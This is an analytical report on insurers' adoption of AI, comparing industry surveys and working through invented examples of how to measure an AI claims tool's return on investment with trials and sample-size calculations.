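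It might not show that top executives are too optimistic, either. BlackRock manages investments for insurers, and its respondents mostly work in investments. In the previous edition, BlackRock's *Global Insurance Report* (2025), the respondents below the top level held senior or mid-level investment roles. Someone who buys bonds for an insurer may not know that the claims department already uses an AI tool. A chief executive is more likely to know, but may have heard only the project team's favorable account.

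Employees who handle policies and claims can say more reliably than executives whether they use AI every day. Capgemini surveyed 809 of these employees in 16 markets, separately from its survey of executives. Among claims adjusters, 34% used document or image analysis tools daily. Among underwriters, 31% used a workbench, the software in which they process applications, with AI recommendations. By contrast, 87% of employees used publicly available generative AI tools.

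An insurer can have an AI system in production that most of the relevant staff don't use on a given day, while many of them use a public chatbot instead. Surveys of executives will tend to count the system even if nobody uses it. Counting daily users would measure everyday use better, but only Capgemini's survey of adjusters comes close to this.

### Which AI counts, and what the sponsors sell

Whether an old pricing model counts as AI makes no difference to Celent's 66%, because Celent asks about generative AI separately.

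Capgemini's report defines AI broadly and includes predictive models, but Capgemini assessed how advanced each insurer was only by its stage of adopting generative and agentic AI. If the 60% figure comes from the same assessment, an insurer that has priced its policies with machine learning for ten years could still be counted as "exploring" AI. This would help explain how Capgemini can also report that most insurers have adopted AI and gained some efficiency from it.

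Capgemini's press release *The moment of AI truth for property & casualty insurance* (2026) describes "only 10% of the industry successfully scaling AI". Capgemini scored insurers on their own answers about matters such as governance, training and technology, and the 10% are the top tenth, which it called "trailblazers". That share would still be 10% if every insurer doubled its use of AI, so it doesn't measure how many insurers have succeeded.

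Capgemini has a commercial reason to stress how many insurers are stuck at the pilot stage. It sells a service to help them move past it and, in the words of its report, "break out of the AI purgatory". Verisk, like Moody's, gains more from a high adoption figure. It asks readers who download its white paper to let it contact them with offers.

These interests can matter even if neither company changed any answers, because a sponsor chooses whom to invite, what to ask and which result to put in the headline. But commercial interest can't explain every difference. Moody's and AM Best both rate insurers, yet their results are 26 points apart. Celent describes most insurers as beginners, even though its article appeared on a software company's website.

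### How far agentic AI has got

Seven of the 42 insurers that Datos Insights surveyed (17%) were running agentic AI. With a sample this small, the share among all US insurers could be anywhere from about 8% to 31%, even if the sample were random. Datos Insights says the technology was barely present in insurers' operations a year earlier.

Pilots have spread much faster. According to Simmons and Barnes-Cook, the share of large insurers with an agentic pilot rose from 22% in 2025 to 74% in the second quarter of 2026, and the share of midsize insurers from 4% to 24%. If even half of the pilots at large insurers lead to live systems, Datos Insights' 17% will soon be out of date. But pilots can run for a long time. AIG, which has more money to spend on AI than most insurers, still had its agents in beta testing in May 2026.

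Software companies have published other figures, but these are weaker evidence. In an international study commissioned by Sapiens, which sells software to insurers, 87% of insurers prioritized agentic AI but only 16% had adopted it, according to Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026). The 16% is close to Datos Insights' figure, which is mildly reassuring because a seller of AI has little reason to understate adoption. But the countries and questions differed, so the match may be a coincidence. The 87% describes intentions, which insurers can state without acting on them.

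Camunda, which sells automation software, found that 69% of organisations said they used AI agents, but only 11% of agentic use cases had reached production, according to Insurance Post's *Agentic AI vision fails to match reality for two-thirds of insurance firms*. The first figure counts organisations and the second counts use cases, so either one alone could mislead readers about how widely agents are used. Both would be true if, for example, each organisation using agents had tried nine use cases and put one into production.

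The outsourcing and data company EXL gives the most enthusiastic account. According to Carrier Management, EXL found agentic AI advancing fastest in risk management, actuarial work, underwriting and customer experience, where it handled complex processes across several systems. EXL's sample of more than 300 covered several industries, so the number of insurers was smaller. "Advancing fastest" also doesn't show how common agentic AI is, since its use could quadruple from 1% of insurers to 4% and still be rare.

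There is also no agreed definition of an agent. One company may use the word for a chatbot that can look up a policy number, while another may reserve it for a system that takes an application through several steps by itself. Loose definitions probably inflate the published figures. The safest reading is that many large insurers are testing agents and a minority of all insurers have one in live use.

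### What the surveys agree on

These surveys are all compatible with the view that most North American insurers have AI in live use somewhere in the business, but most are not yet advanced in using it. Moody's, Celent and Datos Insights all support the finding of widespread live use in North America. AM Best's 41% doesn't contradict it, because a company with a single live tool could have answered no to a question about core business areas. Capgemini's 60% is the hardest to reconcile, but it fits if it describes insurers' overall progress with newer kinds of AI. Capgemini's sample also extends well beyond North America.

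The evidence on how advanced insurers' use of AI is is more consistent. Only about a fifth of AM Best's respondents called themselves advanced, and Celent and Capgemini both place most insurers at an early stage. Moody's finding is compatible with this because an insurer can have AI in production in several departments and still use it for little more than summarising documents.

The two comparable figures for AI use across core operations, which is what Moody's asked about, are 41% in November 2025 and two-thirds in October 2026. The share probably rose between those dates and may now be over half. Brokers are harder to judge because Moody's combines them with insurers, and the surveys of independent agencies range from 14% to 63%.

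## How can an insurer tell whether an AI system pays?

An insurer can find out by comparing work done with the system to similar work done without it, turning the difference into money and subtracting every cost. The formula is

ROI = (benefit − cost) / cost

over a stated period. The costs are mostly on invoices. The benefit is harder to find, because it depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened over the same period without the system.

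The period over which an insurer measures ROI can change the result. Businesses in Gallagher's survey expected to wait 28 months on average for a return on their AI investment, Insurance Journal reported. If such a business calculated its ROI after a year, it might well find a loss even on a project that was going to plan.

### The five steps, using an invented claims tool

Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and buys a tool that reads the documents on each new claim and drafts a summary for the adjuster. All the figures for this insurer are invented.

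The first step is to define the task narrowly enough to time it, for example "from opening a new claim to deciding whether the policy covers it". Many published gains are too vague for this. In KPMG's *From experimentation to execution* (2026), an executive at the firm, which advises insurers on AI, describes speeding up tasks "from hours to minutes". Calculating a return would require knowing which tasks, how often they come up and what the AI costs. For example, cutting a two-hour job to ten minutes saves less than four hours a year if the job comes up only twice a year.

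Next, the insurer records a baseline, the level of each measure before the tool arrives. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, written for its own departments, recommends planning the baseline early and writing down exactly how people do the work now. Once every adjuster has the tool, it is too late to time the old process. Our insurer records that the task takes 120 minutes on average, along with the average payment and the share of claims it has to reopen.

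The third step is to choose a comparison group of claims that adjusters handle without the tool. Suppose the comparison shows that the tool saves 20 minutes a claim.

Then come the costs. The insurer's own staff time is the easiest to forget, because no supplier sends a bill for it.

| Cost | Per year |
|---|---|
| Licences | $350,000 |
| Computing charges | $150,000 |
| Integration with the claims system ($900,000 once, spread over three years) | $300,000 |
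| Human review of the summaries (2.5 minutes a claim at $60 an hour) | $250,000 |
| Compliance and testing | $150,000 |
| Total | $1,200,000 |

Computing charges can also grow quickly once staff get used to a tool. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company that put no limit on their use of AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per programmer. The number of code changes each programmer proposed rose to only about 1.7 times its earlier level, so the tool's cost per change went up more than tenfold. An insurer that estimates its computing charges from a short pilot could therefore greatly underestimate them.

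The last step is to turn the effect into money. Twenty minutes on each of 100,000 claims is about 33,300 hours. At $60 an hour for an adjuster's pay and benefits, that is worth $2.0 million, and the ROI is

($2.0m − $1.2m) / $1.2m = 67%

This figure assumes that every hour saved is worth its full cost to the insurer. But an adjuster who finishes a task 20 minutes early still draws the same salary. The insurer spends less only if it pays for less overtime, uses fewer contractors, leaves a vacancy open or takes on more claims without hiring. If half of the hours lead to lower spending, the benefit is $1.0 million and the ROI is

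($1.0m − $1.2m) / $1.2m = −17%

To break even, the insurer has to turn 60% of the saved hours into lower spending. The remaining hours may still be useful, since adjusters could return calls sooner or look harder at difficult claims, but the insurer should measure those improvements directly. If it counts both the hours at full price and what the adjusters achieve in them, it counts the same benefit twice.

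These results come from spreading the integration cost over three years. In the first year, the insurer pays the full $900,000 for integration plus $900,000 in running costs. Even counting every hour saved, the first-year ROI is only 11%. On the cash basis, which counts only lower spending, the tool saves $1.0 million a year and costs $0.9 million to run. At $100,000 a year, recovering the integration cost would take nine years, and the insurer will probably have replaced the tool by then.

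### What happens if claim payments change

The calculation so far leaves out claim payments, the insurer's largest expense. At an average of $6,000 a claim, they total $600 million a year, 500 times what the tool costs. If the tool changes payments by 0.5%, or $30 a claim, the difference is $3 million a year, more than the value of all the time it saves.

| What counts as a benefit | Annual benefit | ROI |
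|---|---|---|
| Every hour saved | $2.0m | 67% |
| Only the half of the hours that lower spending | $1.0m | −17% |
| The same half, with claim payments 0.5% lower | $4.0m | 233% |
| The same half, with claim payments 0.5% higher | −$2.0m | −267% |

AI summaries could lower or raise claim payments. A summary might mention an earlier claim for the same roof damage, which the adjuster would otherwise have paid for twice. Or it might leave out an exclusion, and the adjuster would pay for damage the policy doesn't cover. Adjusters who trust the summaries may also ask fewer questions, which could change payments in either direction.

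Lower payments are a benefit only if they are correct. If the tool leads adjusters to pay customers less than their policies require, the insurer still owes the difference and may have to pay it later, with legal costs.

### Why a 0.5% change is hard to detect

Most claim payments are small, but a few house fires or serious injuries cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and one group of claims can easily have more of these than another by chance. Suppose the standard deviation, which measures how widely payments spread around their average, is $12,000, twice the average payment.

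Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give a common rule for the number of cases needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 16 × variance / difference²

The variance is the standard deviation squared. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a difference of $30,

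n = 16 × 12,000² / 30² = 2,560,000

The insurer would need 2.56 million claims with the tool and another 2.56 million without it. At 100,000 claims a year, the test would take 51 years.

The same rule also gives the smallest difference an insurer can expect to detect with a given number of claims. If it splits one year's claims into two groups of 50,000, that difference is the square root of 16 × 12,000² / 50,000, or about $215 a claim, which is 3.6% of the average payment. Over 100,000 claims, it would be worth $21.5 million a year, about 18 times the cost of the tool. A tool that reads documents is unlikely to change payments by that much, so the test would probably detect no effect even if the tool was excellent or harmful.

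With 50,000 claims in each group, the 95% margin of error is about $149 a claim, or nearly $15 million a year. That is more than 1,200 percentage points of ROI in either direction. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't mean there was no difference, though a manager could easily read it that way.

*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement Capabilities* (2024) suggests that anyone without earlier results should plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Here that would be a fall of $2 a claim, which would be enough to break even because the tool loses $200,000 a year on the cash basis. Detecting a difference that small would take 576 million claims in each group.

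Advertisers have a similar problem. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, studied 25 large experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. Individual customers' spending varied so much that the median confidence interval for ROI was over 100 percentage points wide. According to a World Bank blog post on the study, only three were precise enough to distinguish an ROI of 0% from one of 50%. The experiments were randomised and included far more people than most insurers have claims, so an insurer that can't measure AI's effect on its claim payments hasn't necessarily been careless.

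Time savings are much easier to measure than changes in payments, because handling times vary less and the expected effect is larger. If a task takes 120 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 90, the insurer needs 324 claims in each group (16 × 90² / 20²) to detect a saving of 20 minutes. It could finish that test within a few weeks. This gives insurers a practical reason to report time savings, even though payments matter more to the financial result.

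An insurer could shorten the payments test by comparing each payment with the amount its severity model predicted when the claim arrived. If the model explains half of the variance in payments, the test needs half as many claims, but collecting them would still take about 26 years.

A better option is to have senior adjusters reopen a sample of closed files and work out what the insurer should have paid. The industry calls any overpayment "claims leakage". Leakage varies much less from claim to claim than payments do. If its standard deviation is $1,000, the insurer can detect a $100 change in average leakage with 1,600 reviews in each group. At an hour a review, that would cost $192,000. Detecting a $30 change would require nearly 18,000 reviews in each group and cost $2.1 million, more than the tool itself. Senior adjusters can also make mistakes or disagree about the right payment.

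So our insurer could, at a reasonable cost, rule out a large increase in overpayments, but it could not tell whether its ROI was positive or negative once payments were included.

### Randomised assignment

A randomised comparison is the most reliable. When each claim arrives, software randomly selects whether the adjuster gets the tool's summary. Storms, inflation and unusual customers then affect both groups about equally, and the sample-size rule allows for the remaining chance differences. According to the UK guidance, digital systems suit this method because an organisation can control exactly who uses them and when.

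The insurer can randomise by claim, by adjuster or by day. Randomising by claim gives the most information, but each adjuster has to keep switching between two ways of working. According to the guidance, this can cause confusion and produce results unlike those of normal use. Adjusters may also learn from the tool. If they learn from its summaries to look for a particular exclusion, they will also look for it in claims handled without the tool, and the measured difference will shrink.

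Randomising adjusters avoids the switching but needs more claims. One adjuster's claims resemble each other, since a slow worker is slow on most of them, so 100 claims from one person provide less information than one claim from each of 100 people. In a website example from Zhou and colleagues, a test that assigned users at random needed 3,986 visits in each group, whereas a formula that wrongly treated the visits as independent gave 1,440. For our insurer, if 5% of the variation in handling time comes from differences between adjusters and each handles 100 claims, the test needs about 1,930 claims in each group instead of 324, or about 20 adjusters with the tool and 20 without.

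A small team could randomly choose which adjusters use the tool each day. If six of twelve adjusters used it each day for 20 days, the team would have 120 adjuster-days with the tool and 120 without.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run such studies of AI, nearly all of them randomised, to describe what goes wrong. People in the group without AI may use it anyway. If adjusters without the tool paste documents into a free public chatbot, the insurer is comparing its tool with that chatbot, and the tool will seem to save less time. People also pass on tips to colleagues in the other group. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the result is an average for two different products.

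Expectations can also distort a trial, because adjusters know whether they have the tool. Those who have it may work faster because they expect to, or because they want to keep it. The insurer can at least avoid telling the senior adjusters who review the files which ones involved AI. Other remedies mentioned in the interviews include asking the supplier for a version of the model that won't change during the trial, and offering an "amnesty" at the end so that people can admit to breaking the rules and the researchers can exclude their data.

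Even a sound trial can mislead if the insurer picks the wrong measure. The UK guidance gives an invented example in which an AI system flags grant applications that may be fraudulent. Officers with the system reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, and officers without it reject 5% of a similar number. Applicants overturn the same share of rejections on appeal in both groups, and the guidance takes this as a sign that the system did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications. But officers with the system rejected twice as many applications, so if 4% of rejections were overturned in each group, about 80 applicants would win their appeals in that group and about 40 in the other. An insurer testing a fraud model should therefore count successful appeals as a share of all claims received, although this would still miss customers who were wrongly refused and never appealed.

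### Staggered rollout

Many insurers will not want to withhold a tool from some staff for a trial. But they can rarely give it to everyone at once, so they can compare offices that already have it with offices still waiting. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies make too little use of such comparisons, which take little extra effort because companies often introduce products in phases anyway.

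Suppose our insurer's Dallas office gets the tool in January and its Denver office in July. By June, average handling time has fallen from 120 to 95 minutes in Dallas and from 118 to 113 in Denver. Something other than the tool, such as simpler claims or a new form, probably saved five minutes in both offices. Subtracting Denver's five-minute drop from Dallas's 25-minute drop leaves 20 minutes as the tool's estimated effect. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

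The comparison works only if the two offices would have changed by the same amount without the tool. A hailstorm in Texas would break that assumption. So would choosing Dallas to go first because it has the keenest manager, since that manager might have been speeding up the work anyway. Choosing the order at random helps if there are many offices, but with only two, differences between them can still distort the result.

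The comparison is less reliable when employees choose when to start. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Programmers tend to start using a new tool at the beginning of a busy period, so their output would have risen even without it. To measure this effect, the researchers applied their method to a paid GitHub subscription with no AI features. Subscribers' activity rose by 137% in the first week, even though the subscription had no lasting effect.

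The method of analysis also affects the answer. If a tool's benefits grow over time, an office that adopted the tool early is still improving when a later one starts, so using the early office as the comparison will understate the tool's effect on the later one. He and colleagues analysed their 802 programmers in several ways, and their estimates of the average gain after a programmer adopted AI ranged from about 14% to 42%. An insurer should choose its method before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to report the highest figure.

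### Before-and-after comparison

The simplest method is to compare this year's figures with last year's, but it is also the weakest, because the insurer credits the tool with everything else that changed. If a mild winter reduces the average payment from $6,000 to $5,700, a before-and-after comparison will show a saving of $30 million, 25 times the tool's cost, even if the tool did nothing.

An insurer that buys a tool after an unusually bad year will probably see an improvement whatever it buys, because the next year is likely to be closer to normal. Slow claims can also distort the results. Six months after the tool arrives, adjusters have closed mostly simple new claims, and the expensive ones are still open. If the insurer compares these closed claims with all of last year's, the tool will seem to have made claims faster and cheaper.

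At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the estimated gain from AI depended a lot on the method. The company aimed to double the number of code changes per programmer, and the average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times. When the researchers compared programmers who had started using AI with colleagues whose use hadn't changed in the same months, they found a gain of 1.46 times. The rest of the increase was shared by all the programmers. Some of it may also have been due to AI, such as software that reviewed everyone's code, so the true effect could be anywhere between the two figures.

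Whichever comparison an insurer uses, it is safer to measure at several points and leave the first few weeks out of the ROI. A measurement in the first month can be too high because people are still experimenting. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, programmers who adopted AI agents that work alongside them recorded 259% more code changes in the first week, but only 109% more about six months later. An early measurement can also miss gains that come with experience. In the study by He and colleagues, the initial gain was only about 12%, and it was larger among programmers who had used AI more.

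### More activity, but less extra output

Even a fair comparison can measure the wrong thing. Insurers often have counts of AI activity, such as summaries written or documents read, because the software records them automatically. The programmer studies suggest that such counts can rise much faster than the output the business needs.

Demirer and colleagues followed software through each stage of production. With all three generations of AI tools that they studied, programmers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install). More new apps also appeared in large app stores, but people's total use of new apps did not rise. A company that measured its return in lines of code would therefore greatly overestimate it.

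The researchers say this is because people still have to review, combine and release the code, and AI has sped up those stages less. A similar bottleneck could form at an insurer when adjusters decide claims. If the claims tool lets staff prepare 600 files a day instead of 400, but the adjusters can decide only 420, the insurer settles 5% more claims and the backlog grows by 180 files a day.

Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula. If the output of one stage rises by a factor A, and people put in the same effort at the next stage, the output of that next stage rises by a factor of

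(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the numbers to fit their results for the earliest AI tools, which only completed lines of code. Doubling the output of one stage would raise the next stage's output by 43% and that of the stage after it by 25%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. These numbers are for software and probably don't apply to claims, but gains should shrink from stage to stage wherever each stage needs both the previous stage's output and people's time. Newer tools can also take over some of the later stages, which would preserve more of the gain.

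He and colleagues found that the number of proposed code changes at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review replaced much of the missing human review. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers note that their checks don't show how much the extra code was worth.

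Less checking of an AI system's output can make its ROI look better. If our insurer's adjusters stopped reviewing the summaries, its costs would fall by $250,000 and its cash ROI would rise from −17% to 5%. But an extra $2.50 in mistaken payments per claim would cancel that saving, and a year-long test that can't detect a change smaller than $215 would almost certainly miss it.

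## Why do most insurers not track the returns consistently?

The main reasons are probably organisational. Many insurers don't decide what to measure before they introduce an AI system, and often nobody is responsible for comparing its costs with its benefits afterwards. Not tracking returns can be sensible when the tool is cheap.

In AM Best's survey of roughly 150 companies, only 13% of respondents were very confident that their organisation could measure AI's ROI accurately, Insurance Journal reported. Some of the other 87% may have been fairly confident, but the result is consistent with Datos Insights' finding that fewer than a quarter of carriers could measure their returns.

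AM Best attributes the difficulty to timing. Jason Hopper, one of its research directors, said the technology was still new and its cost benefits would "likely take years to materialize". Celent's yearly surveys support his point that the technology is new, since they imply that more than half of the insurers now using generative AI have had it for only about two years.

Slow benefits explain why an insurer has no return to report yet, but not why it isn't keeping records, because it has to measure the baseline before it starts using the system, however long the benefits take.

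Many insurers don't seem to keep records of their returns from AI. Capgemini reports that 42% of the property and casualty insurers it surveyed track no AI metrics. Elsewhere it says the same 42% set no performance indicators for AI, and Capgemini's *The intelligence era in P&C* (2026) says they haven't measured outcomes. The last description can't be right, because only 37% had not measured AI's effect on their costs. The 42% more likely set no indicators in advance. At least a few of them still gave a figure for cost savings, which may have been little more than an estimate.

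### Missing baselines and slow claims

Capgemini and AM Best asked insurers what makes AI hard to adopt, which is slightly different from what makes its returns hard to measure, so the evidence for most of the causes below is indirect.

An insurer that sets no indicators has little reason to record a baseline. According to Capgemini, only 24% of the insurers it classes as mainstream systematically track their AI experiments and what they learn from them, compared with 69% of those in its top tenth. *'Saving time is not our ROI'* (Lucas, 2026) reports on a discussion among American insurance technology leaders and concludes that most organisations do not yet have the discipline to measure what automation delivers.

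Old computer systems can prevent even a disciplined insurer from recording a baseline. In AM Best's survey, 45% of respondents named data readiness as a top challenge and 41% named integrating older systems. Many of these systems store data in inconsistent formats. If one claims system records when an adjuster opened a file and another records only the date of payment, the insurer can't calculate an average handling time across both. Only 12% of insurers in Capgemini's survey rated their data as highly ready for AI, according to Risk & Insurance's *Most P&C Insurers Stuck in AI Pilot Mode* (2026).

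Slow claims make returns hard to measure mainly for tools that help choose or price risks. An insurer might use AI to select liability customers in 2026 and still be paying injury claims against them in 2031. Until then, the loss ratio on those policies depends largely on reserves, which are estimates. If the insurer also introduces a severity model that sets reserves 5% lower, the loss ratio will improve immediately, even though the claims themselves cost no less. The insurer will find out whether the lower reserves were right only as it pays the claims.

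But slow claims can't be the main reason for weak tracking. The most common live uses Datos Insights found all involved reading and summarising documents, and an insurer can time that work within weeks.

### Bundled software and overlapping projects

To calculate a return, an insurer also needs to know what the AI costs, which can be hard to work out when it comes inside other software. A supplier might raise the annual fee for a claims system from $2.0 million to $2.2 million and add AI summaries, a new payment screen and better security. The AI could account for none, some or all of the $200,000 increase, and the invoice won't show how much. Since 68% of AM Best's survey respondents get some of their AI from third parties, many could have this problem, though the survey doesn't show how often suppliers bundle AI with other features.

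A survey of managing general agents (MGAs) and similar firms suggests that some companies use AI without a separate budget for it. Recamara, in *Gallagher*, cites the survey by Gallagher's claims-handling company, Gallagher Bassett, in which 61.3% of the firms used AI but only 35.5% were actively budgeting for AI tools. Even if every firm with a budget used AI, about 42% of the users had no budget for it. Some of their AI may have been free or included in software they already paid for.

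Insurers also tend to introduce several systems at once. KPMG describes insurers listing hundreds of possible uses for AI in spreadsheets and then working through them one by one. If a claims department adopts a document reader, a fraud model and a new telephone system in the same year, three project teams may each take credit for the same fall in costs. Together they could report savings of $4.5 million when the department's costs fell by only $3.0 million, which would give the finance director good reason to distrust each team's figure.

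Conversely, every project can report a gain while the company's results don't improve. A white paper described in PropertyCasualty360's *If artificial intelligence is supposed to transform insurance* (2026) attributes this to disconnected tools spread across IT and innovation teams. It argues that each tool may bring a small improvement while the expense ratio rises and work takes as long as before.

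### Separate budgets and reluctant sponsors

At the hypothetical insurer in the previous section, the IT department might pay the $1.2 million a year for the claims tool while the claims department gets the saved hours. The head of IT's job is done once the tool works. The head of claims gets the tool free, so has no reason to ask whether the hours are worth $1.2 million. The head of IT knows the cost and the head of claims knows the hours saved, but neither has to compare them.

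Unclear ownership of AI projects seems to be common. In Capgemini's survey, 55% of insurers named it as a barrier, and only 30% of mainstream insurers had teams from several departments working towards shared targets. Eric Merville, claims director at the insurer Generali, argues in Capgemini's report that business units should be accountable for AI, because projects led by IT can lack business context. Charging the claims department for the tool would be a simple way to do this, since its head would then want to know what the department was getting for its money.

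The executive who argued for the purchase could ask for an evaluation but often has little to gain from one, because a good result only confirms what the board already believes. If the result is bad, the executive may lose the budget and some reputation.

Short deadlines make this worse. Capgemini cites a finding that 47% of AI decision-makers in financial services need a positive return within a year. The invented claims tool would miss that target, since in its first year it costs $1.8 million, including integration, and lowers spending by $1.0 million, for an ROI of −44%. A sponsor with a one-year deadline would therefore have an incentive to report how many summaries the tool had written instead of its ROI.

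Capgemini also found that AI programmes depend on individual champions. When the person who knows a project best is also its strongest supporter, the company may have nobody both able and willing to judge it. This is probably the hardest cause to confirm with a survey, because few executives would admit to avoiding measurement. But executives do seem more confident than the evidence justifies. In KPMG's survey of American insurance executives, 59% were confident that their company led its peers in adopting AI, although most companies can't be leaders.

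Unclear ownership and missing indicators are the best supported of these causes. They are also the easiest to fix, since an insurer can choose a measure and name someone responsible for it without changing any software.

### Rising spending on back-office savings

Much of the spending goes toward making existing work cheaper. *Insurers rate themselves AI leaders but none has rebuilt distribution around it* (Recamara, September 2026) reports KPMG's finding that spending still focused on back-office savings instead of the parts of the business that deal with brokers. Beinsure's *Why Insurers Are Still Struggling to Turn AI into Real Transformation* (2026) reports that KPMG also found many insurers using AI in existing processes without rethinking how they create and measure value.

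A focus on back-office savings should make tracking easier, because an insurer can see its processing costs more directly than the reasons a broker chose its quote. Consistent with this, Capgemini found that 37% of insurers had not measured AI's effect on costs, compared with 50% for revenue and 56% for the time needed to bring products to market.

But KPMG (2026) also counts fraud detection and automated claims processing as back-office work. Both can change how much an insurer pays in claims, where even a valuable effect is hard to detect. Savings on ordinary paperwork can be hard to find too, because they often come a few minutes at a time. In Capgemini's research, 47% of employees with access to AI tools said their workday had not changed after 18 months. If that is accurate, some insurers that don't track their returns would find little by tracking them.

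Spending is rising anyway. In November, Sanjose (2026) reported in *Insurance AI spend soars as measurable returns stay out of reach* that heavy investment in insurers' technology had yet to improve performance across whole companies. The summary published with the article doesn't name the research behind this finding. BCG had reached a similar conclusion in March, but it may not be the source.

BCG (2026) expected property and casualty insurers to increase their AI spending from 0.6% of revenue to 1.9%. For an insurer with revenue of $100 million and an underwriting profit of $3 million, the extra $1.3 million would use up more than 40% of that profit unless the AI earned some of it back. BCG's evidence on returns is less precise, because its finding that 38% of these insurers get value at scale probably comes from a study that included only 56 of them, which would give a margin of error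 of about 13 points.

Simplifai, which sells automation software to insurers, combined data from several consultancies and the reinsurer Swiss Re. It reported that 83% of insurers were spending more than $5 million a year on generative AI, but fewer than 15% saw a measurable effect on their combined ratio, loss ratio or processing times, according to Insurance Times' *‘Insurance doesn’t have an AI problem, it has a strategy execution problem’* (2026). The spending figure is hard to reconcile with Datos Insights' finding that 70% of insurers spent less than $500,000 on AI, though Simplifai's sources may have surveyed much larger companies.

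The 15% is also ambiguous, because a low share could mean that the AI achieved little, that the insurers measured badly, or that storms and other changes hid the effect.

### Do other industries measure better?

In Gallagher's survey of more than 1,200 businesses around the world, 63% said they were measuring AI's ROI. Insurance Journal describes these businesses as "actively" measuring it, and Recamara uses the word "formally", but neither word means that they measure it consistently.

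The result is compatible with Moody's finding even if insurers measure ROI as often as everyone else. Out of 100 insurers, 63 would then measure ROI and 37 would not. Most of the 100 would lack consistent tracking if at least 14 of the 63 measured only some of their systems, or measured once and stopped. That seems likely, given how many AI projects a large company runs.

Businesses expected to wait an average of 28 months for a return, which also suggests that many are tracking forecasts. With that wait, a company that started using AI in January 2025 would see its return in May 2027. In late 2026 it could truthfully say that it measures ROI, but most of the benefit in its spreadsheet would still be a prediction.

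Insurance Times reported that in a KPMG survey of 110 insurance chief executives, 67% expected a return on AI within one to three years, compared with 21% in 2024. They may be wrong, but boards that expect a return by a certain date will probably start asking for the figures.

Many companies in other industries, like insurers, seem to adopt AI without redesigning jobs around it. In a 2026 cross-industry survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI, even though access to approved AI tools had grown by about half in a year, according to Beinsure's *Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026). If jobs stay the same, the time that employees save may never lower the company's spending. Deloitte also found that only 21% of companies had mature arrangements for overseeing AI agents, while nearly three-quarters planned to use agents within two years. These figures don't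 show how many companies track ROI, and Deloitte advises companies on this kind of redesign, so it has a commercial interest in finding that they need it.

In *Insurance’s gen AI reckoning has come*, Snape cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) paper suggesting that as many as 95% of firms had yet to see a measurable ROI from AI. In Gallagher's survey, 82% of businesses reported a positive impact. Both could be true if most companies see an improvement but can't put a reliable figure on it. Insurers are therefore probably not unusual in finding returns hard to measure, although slow claims make some of their returns harder to measure than a retailer's, for example.

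### Is tracking worth its cost?

Measurement costs money, and it helps an insurer financially only if the result could change a decision. A check on an AI system is worth paying for when

chance of failure × chance the check reveals it × money saved by stopping > cost of the check

The table applies this to three invented checks, all made one year into a three-year contract that the insurer can leave early. Each check has an 80% chance of revealing a failure.

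| Check | Cost of the check | Saved by stopping a failed system | Chance of failure that justifies the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of a writing assistant for 200 employees | $40,000 | $144,000 | 35% |
| Whether the claims tool lowers spending at all | $40,000 | $1.8 million | 3% |
| Whether the claims tool adds $100 of overpayment per claim | $192,000 | $20 million | 1.2% |

The writing assistant costs $30 a month for each employee. If an employee's time costs $60 an hour, the assistant covers its cost by saving them half an hour a month that they put to good use. A proper trial is worth its cost only if the insurer thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the assistant is useless. Otherwise, the insurer can check the usage records and cancel unused licences.

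The claims tool, by contrast, costs $900,000 a year to run, so stopping it two years early saves $1.8 million if it has brought no benefit. Its possible effect on claim payments matters more, because an extra $100 on each of 100,000 claims would cost $10 million a year. Even a small chance of that justifies having senior adjusters review a sample of files.

Supporters of light tracking can also argue that early projects are worth more than their immediate returns. An insurer that loses $200,000 on a document reader may learn which of its data are unreliable and which staff work well with AI, and its next project may cost less as a result. This is a good argument if the insurer writes down what it learned, but the three-quarters of mainstream insurers that don't systematically track their experiments may spend money learning the same things again.

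The cost of falling behind is harder to estimate. If a rival's AI lets it quote in one day instead of five, brokers may send it their best clients, and an insurer that waits 28 months for proof could lose business that is slow to return. That is a reason to adopt AI early, but an insurer can do so and still measure the results, especially if it introduces the system one office at a time. Many insurers also don't see themselves as in a race. In AM Best's survey, 53% described themselves as cautious pacesetters rather than first movers.

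The main objection to light tracking is that companies keep paying for systems that don't work. Capgemini makes this point about insurers that track nothing, and AM Best's survey figures show how widespread the risk could be. About two-thirds of AM Best's respondents wanted to increase their AI investment over the next one to two years. Even if they included every company that was very confident of measuring ROI, about half of all respondents wanted to spend more without being very confident they could measure it.

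Small purchases can also add up. Twenty tools that each cost $72,000 a year cost $1.44 million a year together, more than the claims tool, though none of them alone would justify a trial. An insurer that doesn't track the return on each tool should still know how much it spends on all of them.

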